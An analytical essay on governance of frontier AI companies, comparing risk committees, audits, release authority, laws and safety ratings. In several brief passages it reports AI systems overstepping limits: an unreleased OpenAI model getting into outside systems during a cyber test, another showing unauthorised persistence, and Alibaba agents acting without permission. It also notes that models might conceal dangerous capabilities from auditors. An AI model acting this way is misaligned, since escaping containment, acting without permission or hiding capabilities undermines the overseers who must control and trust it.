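OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, about a year after the survey. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* reported that chief executive Sam Altman and three other directors led it. Altman was therefore helping to lead the oversight of his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

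OpenAI made the committee independent that September, and Altman was no longer a member. When the company restructured in October 2025, its agreement with Delaware's attorney general gave the committee the power to halt a model's release even if the model was within the company's own risk thresholds. The committee now fits the survey's definition well, although it belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business, and covers safety and security rather than every kind of risk.

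The committee has less control over changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI's staff present important changes to the committee "for oversight", but OpenAI does not say that the committee must approve them. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

Anthropic has put more effort into deciding who chooses its directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. A company controlled by Anthropic's seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

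A board with a majority of directors chosen by outsiders, like Anthropic's, may be more willing to challenge the executives. But a board that meets occasionally and supervises the whole business may miss a poor safety test. A risk committee gives a few directors the time and the duty to look for one. Anthropic's arrangements address directors' incentives rather than their attention, so they are a poor substitute for a committee.

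### Risk officers and central risk functions

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the closest match to the chief risk officer in the survey, although the Anthropic officer also helps decide on releases. Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk works under the executive who approves releases.

At OpenAI, several people share the work of risk management. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the Head of Safety Systems, Head of Preparedness, Chief Information Security Officer, Chief Compliance Officer and General Counsel among those who can propose changes to it. OpenAI does not describe any of them as responsible for risk management as a whole.

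A dispute over this arrangement arose in August 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times had reported that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

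In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks. Constantin concluded that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. The leaders all report to Jain, who could therefore still provide one and would then be the closest thing OpenAI has to a chief risk officer. But if Jain's staff also build the safeguards, someone else needs to challenge their judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

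Even an intact Preparedness team would have been too narrow to be a central risk function. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also narrow, covering severe harms such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

The comparison with the survey is loosest here because experts rated enterprise risk management (ERM), a company-wide system for managing risk, and SaferAI looked for a team. OpenAI says its approach is "informed by" NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, one of the two examples in the survey's statement on ERM. A company can draw ideas from a standard without adopting it, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI has ERM.

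### Outside audits of governance

In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They assess whether models behave as intended and how well the company's safeguards and monitoring work. The protocols provide for a secure workplace on site, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and publication of findings.

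This gives outsiders much better access than a brief test of a finished model. It also answers one of Schuett's 2023 objections to external auditors, that they lack context and see only a single moment. But the assessors are still examining the models and the controls around them. A governance auditor would ask whether the Safety Advisory Group received the assessors' findings in time, and what OpenAI's leaders did about them. Assessors may learn this from talking to employees, but OpenAI hasn't asked them to assess it.

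Anthropic's yearly outside review has nearly the opposite limits. It examines the company's conduct, but only whether the company followed procedure. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as accepting embedded evaluators as well. If Anthropic has both, outsiders will see its models and its paperwork, but their remit will still mostly exclude the powers of its committees.

### Which bodies can stop a release

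A company can have all the governance bodies covered by the survey without giving any of them authority over model releases. The next table shows the powers of these bodies at six developers.

| Company | Who | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends; leaders can reject its advice |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Can halt a release |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decide together |
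| Anthropic | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Must approve a risk report if comparisons with rivals play a major part in the decision |
| Google DeepMind | An unnamed "governance function" | Approves; members unknown |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer | Approves; the board's power is unspecified |
| xAI | Owners of individual risks | Unspecified |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Have authority over risk management |

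Any board can in principle overrule or dismiss the executives, so it could stop a release even at a company without a risk committee. It is harder to ensure that directors learn of a danger before the release. OpenAI's committee is the only body in the table that is outside management and has explicit power to halt any release.

The Safety Advisory Group is closer to the daily work, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives it only an advisory role. This division of powers may soon change. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its safety rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

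OpenAI also stopped some of its own work in 2026, which is rarer than making a written promise and is better evidence. In August it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, so the pause was at least consistent with what the company had promised.

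OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's researchers had raised the concerns behind the delay. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", explaining that it had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this ability against unauthorised behaviour.

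The delay shows that safety concerns can stop a commercially valuable release, but not that a committee can stop one against the leaders' wishes. Public accounts do not establish who made the decision or whether anyone senior opposed it. If the leaders agreed with the researchers, the delay reflected their own caution and did not test the checks on them.

In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a company should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the document would be a full safety case, though OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star".

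According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, several senior people should review the safety case for each training run, and each should be able to veto the run. The reviewers would include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and any incidents, partly through their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

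A veto would give the head of safety more power over a training run than the Safety Advisory Group has over a release. The other reviewers are less independent, because research leaders usually want the run to go ahead. The proposal also leaves a gap at release, when commercial pressure is probably greatest.

By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before its public release. It had also built a system that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system makes such an order take effect much faster, but its value as a check depends on who may give the order.

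### What the law requires

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues noted that the risk management article in the draft EU AI Act did not explicitly mention internal audit, a risk officer, a board risk committee or enterprise risk management. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers most of these practices. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can sign the code to show that it complies with the Act's rules for models that pose systemic risks. It must then give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria.

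The code's safety chapter asks companies to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as research.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to an executive who does not run those activities, such as a chief risk officer.
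- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board whether the company's risk management is adequate.

This is very close to the three lines model. But the code describes these appointments as a way to meet the commitment, lets companies adapt them to their risks, and allows smaller companies simpler arrangements. It does not require companies to give the risk officer or the auditor the power to stop a release. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

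The public can see only part of how companies apply the code. OpenAI calls its *Frontier Governance Framework* a public summary of the framework it maintains for the EU. In the summary, the company assigns oversight for EU purposes to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary that provides its models there, but names no one responsible for assurance. The full document may name someone, in which case European regulators know more about OpenAI's internal audit than the public does.

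California's SB 53 is less demanding about structure and does not require a committee, a risk officer or an internal auditor. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure staff carry it out. A company could comply by accurately describing a weak arrangement and following it. The law also covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, and requires an anonymous channel for staff concerns, with updates to officers and directors at least quarterly.

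Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a finable violation of a company's own framework. OpenAI, for example, names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, but that document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of who governs releases. A court might have to decide whether ignoring the Safety Advisory Group's procedures in the *Preparedness Framework* would violate the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

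### Why companies have not adopted more

Participants in the workshop held alongside the 2023 survey discussed obstacles to best practices. One distinguished obstacles to identifying best practices from obstacles to getting companies to adopt them. The first kind included a lack of criteria for judging audits, disputed definitions, rapid change in the field and disagreement about when AGI might arrive. The second kind included competition, antitrust law and legal liability.

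Working out what to do is easier for governance than for model testing. Banks and professional bodies have defined internal audit and risk committees for decades, but in 2023 there was no agreed way to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Yet companies adopted model testing much sooner. For governance, obstacles to adoption therefore probably matter more than uncertainty about what the practice should be, although the participants were discussing best practices in general and were not asked to explain the absence of auditors.

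Competition is the most obvious obstacle. Besides the reluctance to act alone, participants mentioned a lab's fear that a less responsible developer would overtake it if it slowed down. This fear explains why companies avoid promising to pause. It explains less about audit, because an audit team costs very little compared with training a frontier model and gives rivals no advantage unless its findings delay a release.

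Anthropic's filing fits this distinction. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI also proposed a starting point for shared safety standards in November 2026. A company can hire an auditor without such standards, but they could make it easier to act on the auditor's warnings, since rivals would have to act on similar ones.

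Antitrust law explains even less, because the concern raised at the workshop was about practices that involve cooperation between labs, such as pausing together. A company can appoint its own risk officer, auditor or board committee without talking to a competitor.

Fear of liability is a more convincing explanation for why a company hasn't voluntarily set up internal audit. Auditors write down what has gone wrong, and participants feared that these records of known risks could become evidence in lawsuits. An executive might prefer an informal conversation with the safety team to a report telling the board that staff skipped a required test. California's fines may also tempt companies to write vague promises, although $1 million per violation is a small sum for them. But banks face lawsuits too, and regulators still expect them to have auditors. Companies' fear of liability is a reason for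 legislators to require audits or to protect honest audit reports.

The gap may also look larger than it is because experts could agree with a short, abstract survey statement without consequence to themselves. This can explain the high support, but not why OpenAI has a board committee and no known internal audit team, since experts supported both practices about equally.

The experts' priorities may explain more. The experts supported tests and outside audits of models more strongly than any governance practice, and companies have also adopted these tests and audits more widely. Companies may have given governance lower priority partly because the experts did, or both groups may have followed the field's habit of treating safety as a technical problem.

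Some practices surely exist without appearing in public documents. For example, OpenAI's 2026 framework mentions a Chief Compliance Officer and regular legal and compliance reviews, which the company may have created recently or not described before. Companies have less reason to keep an audit team's structure private than its findings, because they can publish who the auditors report to and what they may examine without revealing anything useful to a thief or a competitor.

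The remaining explanation is that structures from banking may not suit AI research. Stelling and colleagues list four ways frontier AI differs from older dangerous industries. Some harms could be irreversible, capabilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, models might hide what they can do, and competition may push companies to prioritize speed.

These differences affect some practices more than others. A bank's auditors can sample thousands of loans and have a pattern of mistakes corrected while most of the money is safe. A frontier developer makes only a few major releases a year, and a single bad one might be enough for a catastrophe, so an audit that begins after the release could come too late. Auditors could also confirm that staff ran every required test and still miss the danger if a model conceals a dangerous capability. They would have to examine the tests themselves, as well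 as whether staff followed the procedure, before the release.

Pressure to move quickly strengthens the case for internal audit. It gives the people who build a model more reason to accept a doubtful test result, which makes it more important for someone outside their chain of command to review that result. A developer that found ordinary internal audit unsuitable could change when the auditors work and what expertise they have, while keeping their independence and their direct line to the board.

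## Whether the ratings agree, and whether they change companies

SaferAI and the AI Safety Index have both scored Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. If two raters working separately ranked the five companies similarly, readers would have more reason to trust both ratings.

### How closely the rankings match

The next table gives the scores that Stelling and colleagues published for SaferAI in March 2026, the grades that the Future of Life Institute published in July, and each company's rank among the five.

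| Company | SaferAI overall | Index overall | SaferAI governance | Index governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (1st) | 2.66 (1st) | 49% (1st) | B (1st) |
| OpenAI | 33% (2nd) | 2.28 (2nd) | 35% (2nd) | C (2nd) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% (4th) | 2.01 (3rd) | 11% (5th) | C- (3rd) |
| Meta | 21% (3rd) | 1.32 (4th) | 15% (4th) | D+ (4th) |
| xAI | 16% (5th) | 0.65 (5th) | 16% (3rd) | F (5th) |

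A rank correlation measures how similar two orders are. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square it and add up the squares. For n companies, the correlation is:

1 − (6 × sum of squares) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

On overall scores, Google DeepMind and Meta each differ by one place and the other three companies don't differ at all, so the squares add up to 2:

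1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.9

On governance, Google DeepMind and xAI each differ by two places, so the squares add up to 8:

1 − (6 × 8) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.6

Five companies are too few for these figures to show much. Five companies can be ranked in 120 possible orders, and 21 of them have a correlation of 0.6 or higher with the Index's governance order, so a random ranking would do that well about one time in six. Only five orders reach 0.9, so chance is a weaker explanation for the overall result.

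Small changes in the scores also change both correlations a lot. With the Index's Winter 2025 scores, the overall correlation falls to 0.7, because xAI was then 0.07 points ahead of Meta. If SaferAI had given credit for Google DeepMind's councils and its parent company's internal auditors, which the framework leaves out, the company's governance score would have been about 18%. It would then have ranked third, and the governance correlation would have risen to 0.9.

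The two ratings were also done at different times. Before the Index's reviewers began grading in June, Anthropic and Meta had replaced the frameworks that SaferAI scored. The Future of Life Institute says SaferAI had updated its ratings by July, and the newer scores might give a different result. The two governance scores also measure different things, since the Index's governance domain has no indicator on audit, risk officers or risk committees.

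A third ranking, Zach Stein-Perlman's discontinued scorecard AI Lab Watch, also had Anthropic first and xAI last of these five companies in July 2025. But the three raters each put the remaining companies in a different order. From second to fourth, SaferAI has OpenAI, Meta, and Google DeepMind; the Index has OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Meta; and AI Lab Watch had Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta.

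### Why Google DeepMind and Meta change places

SaferAI rates Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to the scores Stelling and colleagues quote.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their focus on what frameworks commit a company to. Meta's framework listed catastrophic outcomes, described how each might happen, and named the capabilities that would make it possible. It earned 41% for this risk modelling, the highest of the twelve companies. Meta also described in more detail how it would monitor models after release. Google DeepMind relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other raters give credit for safety research and model cards, which helps Google DeepMind.

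This explanation fits AI Lab Watch well, because it gave support for safety research a weight of 14%. It fits the Index less well, because the Future of Life Institute has a separate domain for safety frameworks, and reviewers preferred Google DeepMind in that domain too. The margin was wider in Winter 2025 than in 2026.

The reviewers' comments suggest they valued different parts of the documents. They credited Google DeepMind for tying its security levels to those defined by the research organisation RAND. They praised Meta's threat modelling, as SaferAI did, but considered its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. So the ratings disagree partly because the raters judged the frameworks themselves differently. A few debatable marks could also reverse a one-point lead in SaferAI's rating.

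### Shared evidence and shared people

Agreement between the raters is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently. The Future of Life Institute adopted SaferAI's indicators for its safety frameworks domain, and SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind SaferAI's ratings, though the Index's reviewers did all the grading. For the existential safety domain, the institute started from AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research and added newer papers and more companies. Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for the fact that Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

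The expert surveys come from the same network. Stelling and colleagues write that many of their criteria include practices that had broad support in the 2023 survey. Schuett and colleagues list two of the Index's graders, Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, among their respondents. A small community has therefore recommended the practices, turned them into criteria and graded companies on them. Its members may well be right, but they could also be missing the same things, and a high correlation between their ratings would not reveal that.

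The raters draw on each other's work most directly when assessing whistleblowing policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders who want to raise concerns, helped the institute research the quality of companies' policies. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reports that AIWI used data from the Index in its own review of OpenAI's policy, to compare the policy with OpenAI's reported practices.

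### Comparison with environmental and social ratings

Agencies that rate companies' environmental, social and governance conduct for investors also disagree, and researchers have studied why using far more data. Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six agencies' ratings of several hundred companies in *Aggregate Confusion* (2022). The correlations between pairs of agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

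They attributed 56% of the divergence to agencies using different indicators for the same attribute (measurement), 38% to agencies covering different attributes (scope), and only 6% to differences in weights.

The correlation of 0.9 between SaferAI and the Index can't fairly be compared with the 0.54. The five AI companies include one that nearly everyone rates well and one that nearly everyone rates badly, which makes a high correlation easy to reach.

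The study's categories help explain the disagreement over xAI's governance. The biggest difference in scope is that only the Index covers legal structure, and xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024. Measurement differs most clearly on whistleblowing. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for protecting staff who speak up, while the company's whistleblowing policy averaged only 1.0 out of 10 in the Index. Weights probably matter more here than in the environmental and social ratings, because whistleblowing can count for far more in the Index's governance grade than in SaferAI's.

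Berg and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores in particular categories. The Index's grades fit that pattern. Apart from ties, the five companies rank in the same order in all six domains: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI. In SaferAI's ratings, the order is different on each of the four dimensions. The Index's pattern doesn't prove a halo effect, because companies that are careful about one thing may also be careful about others. But the Index's reviewers could grade a company in several domains, so a reviewer's overall opinion of a company could have influenced several of its grades.

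### Whistleblowing policies at OpenAI and Anthropic

The first edition of the Index could not have caused OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy, the best documented candidate for a rating's influence on a company, because the policy came out first. OpenAI first published it in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that the company's confidentiality agreements appeared to make staff seek permission before going to regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* suggests that these complaints may have prompted publication. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent staff from going to regulators.

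In 2025 the Index reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had no public whistleblowing policy. Campaigners repeated the finding in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, and more than 35 signatories joined AIWI in asking companies to publish their policies. AIWI also reviewed OpenAI's three-page policy with outside experts and sent the company 13 recommendations.

OpenAI published a new version, 13 pages long, on 12 January 2026. AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partly addressed eight of its recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. The compliance team now coordinates reports, which reduces the role of the legal team, whose job is to protect the company. Concerns about AI safety have their own category and may go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also promises to acknowledge a report within two business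 days and to check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases.

AIWI's review may have influenced the new policy, but OpenAI told AIWI that it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived. OpenAI (2026) mentions neither AIWI nor any rating in its announcement. California's SB 53, which protects whistleblowers at AI companies, had taken effect eleven days earlier, and the new policy refers to it directly. The law is at least as likely a cause as the review, although AIWI found no explicit commitment in the policy to several things the law requires, such as quarterly reports to officers and directors.

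The sequence of events at Anthropic fits somewhat better with the Index having had an influence. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that, after the Index criticised Anthropic for having no public whistleblowing policy, the company replied in the next survey that it planned to share more soon. Anthropic then published a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, told Transformer that Anthropic seemed to be acting without direct pressure from regulators or a scandal. But Anthropic had also supported SB 53, which California's governor signed that September, and campaigners were asking for the same thing as the Index. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these influenced it.

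The campaign had the opposite effect on at least one company, which sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. Koch declined to name it.

### How companies have responded to the ratings

Most documented responses to the Index consist of companies answering its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the institute called the participation of five companies in the Winter 2025 edition "a win for transparency". Four of the five were American, and Meta was the only American company that refused. Meta answered in 2026, but xAI stopped answering, so the total stayed at five.

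Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Axios in July 2026 that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". Tegmark is well placed to hear about such discussions but also has an interest in the Index's success, and the article gives no example of a decision that changed. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Tegmark cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy as an improvement. That openness consisted largely of answers to the institute's survey, and Google DeepMind still had no public whistleblowing policy in mid-2026.

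Mistral, which came last in the Index in 2026, told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers decide how to adapt a model and can build in the controls they need. Mistral added that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.

The objection is reasonable for some indicators. One covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard once the weights are released. But the objection doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance, since any company can publish a whistleblowing policy or name the person who approves a release. Not all ratings favour closed companies, either. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five developers that release weights outscored the eight that don't in every part of the index. Mistral,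 however, got no points for basic information about its models, such as their size and structure.

Investors and lawmakers could make a rating matter more by acting on it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use scores to judge their exposure to AI risks and that regulators could use them to look for gaps that need new rules, but they give no example of either. Laws' influence on ratings is easier to find, since the Index's reviewers could refer to new laws as background.

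People who want stronger safety controls are also looking beyond reputation. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes growing interest in making companies pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Under such a rule, a well-written framework would not protect a company from paying. Kahn warns that strict liability might not work and could hold back open-source AI. Tegmark also doubts that reputation is enough, and told Kulp that companies should have to convince experts a model is safe before selling it.

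### Better documents or better conduct

Research on other industries gives some reason to expect ratings to change how AI companies behave. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred companies that an agency had rated on their environmental record. Companies with poor ratings later improved more than others, particularly where improvement cost little or the industry was heavily regulated. Stelling and colleagues also cite research suggesting that companies respond when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. Both conditions apply to frontier developers, which compete hard for researchers and face new laws.

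Chatterji and Toffel could measure the improvement because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. Frontier developers publish no comparable figures on governance, such as how often a risk team's objection delayed a release. Raters of AI companies therefore see mostly documents, before and after any change.

If companies respond most readily where improvement is easy, many will begin by rewriting their documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A company's policy staff could work through SaferAI's suggestions for raising each mark without consulting the people who test models. Some of that work would still be worthwhile, because it helps employees to know where to take a concern, and in California a company can now be fined for breaking a written promise.

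OpenAI's revised policy is better, but AIWI found nothing in it about monitoring whether the reporting system works, and no way for employees to appeal an outcome they disagree with. Both omissions concern how the system performs in practice, an area where every company in the Index scored close to zero.

The policy does not seem to have helped OpenAI's governance grade, which fell from C+ to C even though the policy had been public for almost five months when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Reviewers wrote that the company's record on whistleblowing did not match its policy, and cited its dismissal of the executive who had opposed the erotica feature. This is a point in the Index's favour, because companies will find it harder to raise their grades by writing longer documents if the rater considers conduct.

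The ratings have not stopped companies from weakening their most demanding promises. Four companies retreated from their commitments to pause while the institute was grading them. They might have retreated further without the ratings, but there are no unrated leading developers to compare them with. Publishing a whistleblowing policy is easy for a company, but a pause could mean losing its lead, and a slightly lower grade is a weak deterrent against abandoning that commitment.

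### Scores and the incidents of 2026

A rating would be most useful if companies with higher scores went on to behave more safely. The Index's overall score cannot be used to test this fairly, because one of its six domains covers current harms and, since 2026, safety incidents. SaferAI's scores are more suitable because they are based only on frameworks.

The Future of Life Institute lists serious matters for all five companies. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to users' deaths. A jury finding over children's safety cost Meta $375 million, and people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of minors. Anthropic is reportedly linked to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, contrasts this link with Anthropic's first place in the Index. Anthropic's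 chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision. If a company doesn't know how a customer used its model, it cannot tell whether its rules worked.

For current harms, reviewers gave Anthropic a B-, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D- and xAI an F. These grades have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with SaferAI's overall scores. However, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C- without any safety framework, better than Meta and xAI, which have one. Frameworks deal with catastrophic risks and may do little to prevent a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, so grades in this domain are weak evidence for or against them. Many of the events the reviewers considered also happened before SaferAI published its scores, so the scores did not predict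 them.

The problems that led OpenAI to pause some of its training in August and September 2026 are closer to what frameworks are meant to prevent. If these events were counted against the company, they would suggest that a high score means little, since SaferAI had ranked OpenAI second. But the pauses could also count in its favour, because OpenAI stopped expensive work when something went wrong. A researcher would have to decide which way to count a pause before looking at the scores.

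The larger problem is that outsiders mostly learn about such events from the companies themselves. If one company discloses eight of its ten incidents in a year and another discloses two of its twenty, the safer company appears to have four times as many. Raters also reward openness, and the Index has an indicator for reporting serious incidents, so the first company would probably score higher despite its longer public list of failures. Comparing scores with known incidents could therefore make a good rating look useless, or even like a sign of more incidents.

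Similarly, in the Index's section on risk assessment, only OpenAI explained how its outside testing relates to its own staff's use of new models. It admitted that outsiders had finished testing only "after some period of broad internal use". The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use, but made no such recommendation to the companies that had disclosed nothing on the subject. Reviewers were kinder to Alibaba Cloud, giving it credit for properly handling an incident in which its AI agents had acted without permission.

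How capable and popular a company's models are also affects how many incidents it has. A weak model cannot break out of a test environment, and a chatbot with few users will rarely feature in a lawsuit. A fairer test would compare SaferAI's March 2026 scores with later incidents revealed by regulators, courts or outside researchers, adjusting for each model's abilities and number of users. Even then, with twelve companies, the test would detect only a very strong relationship.
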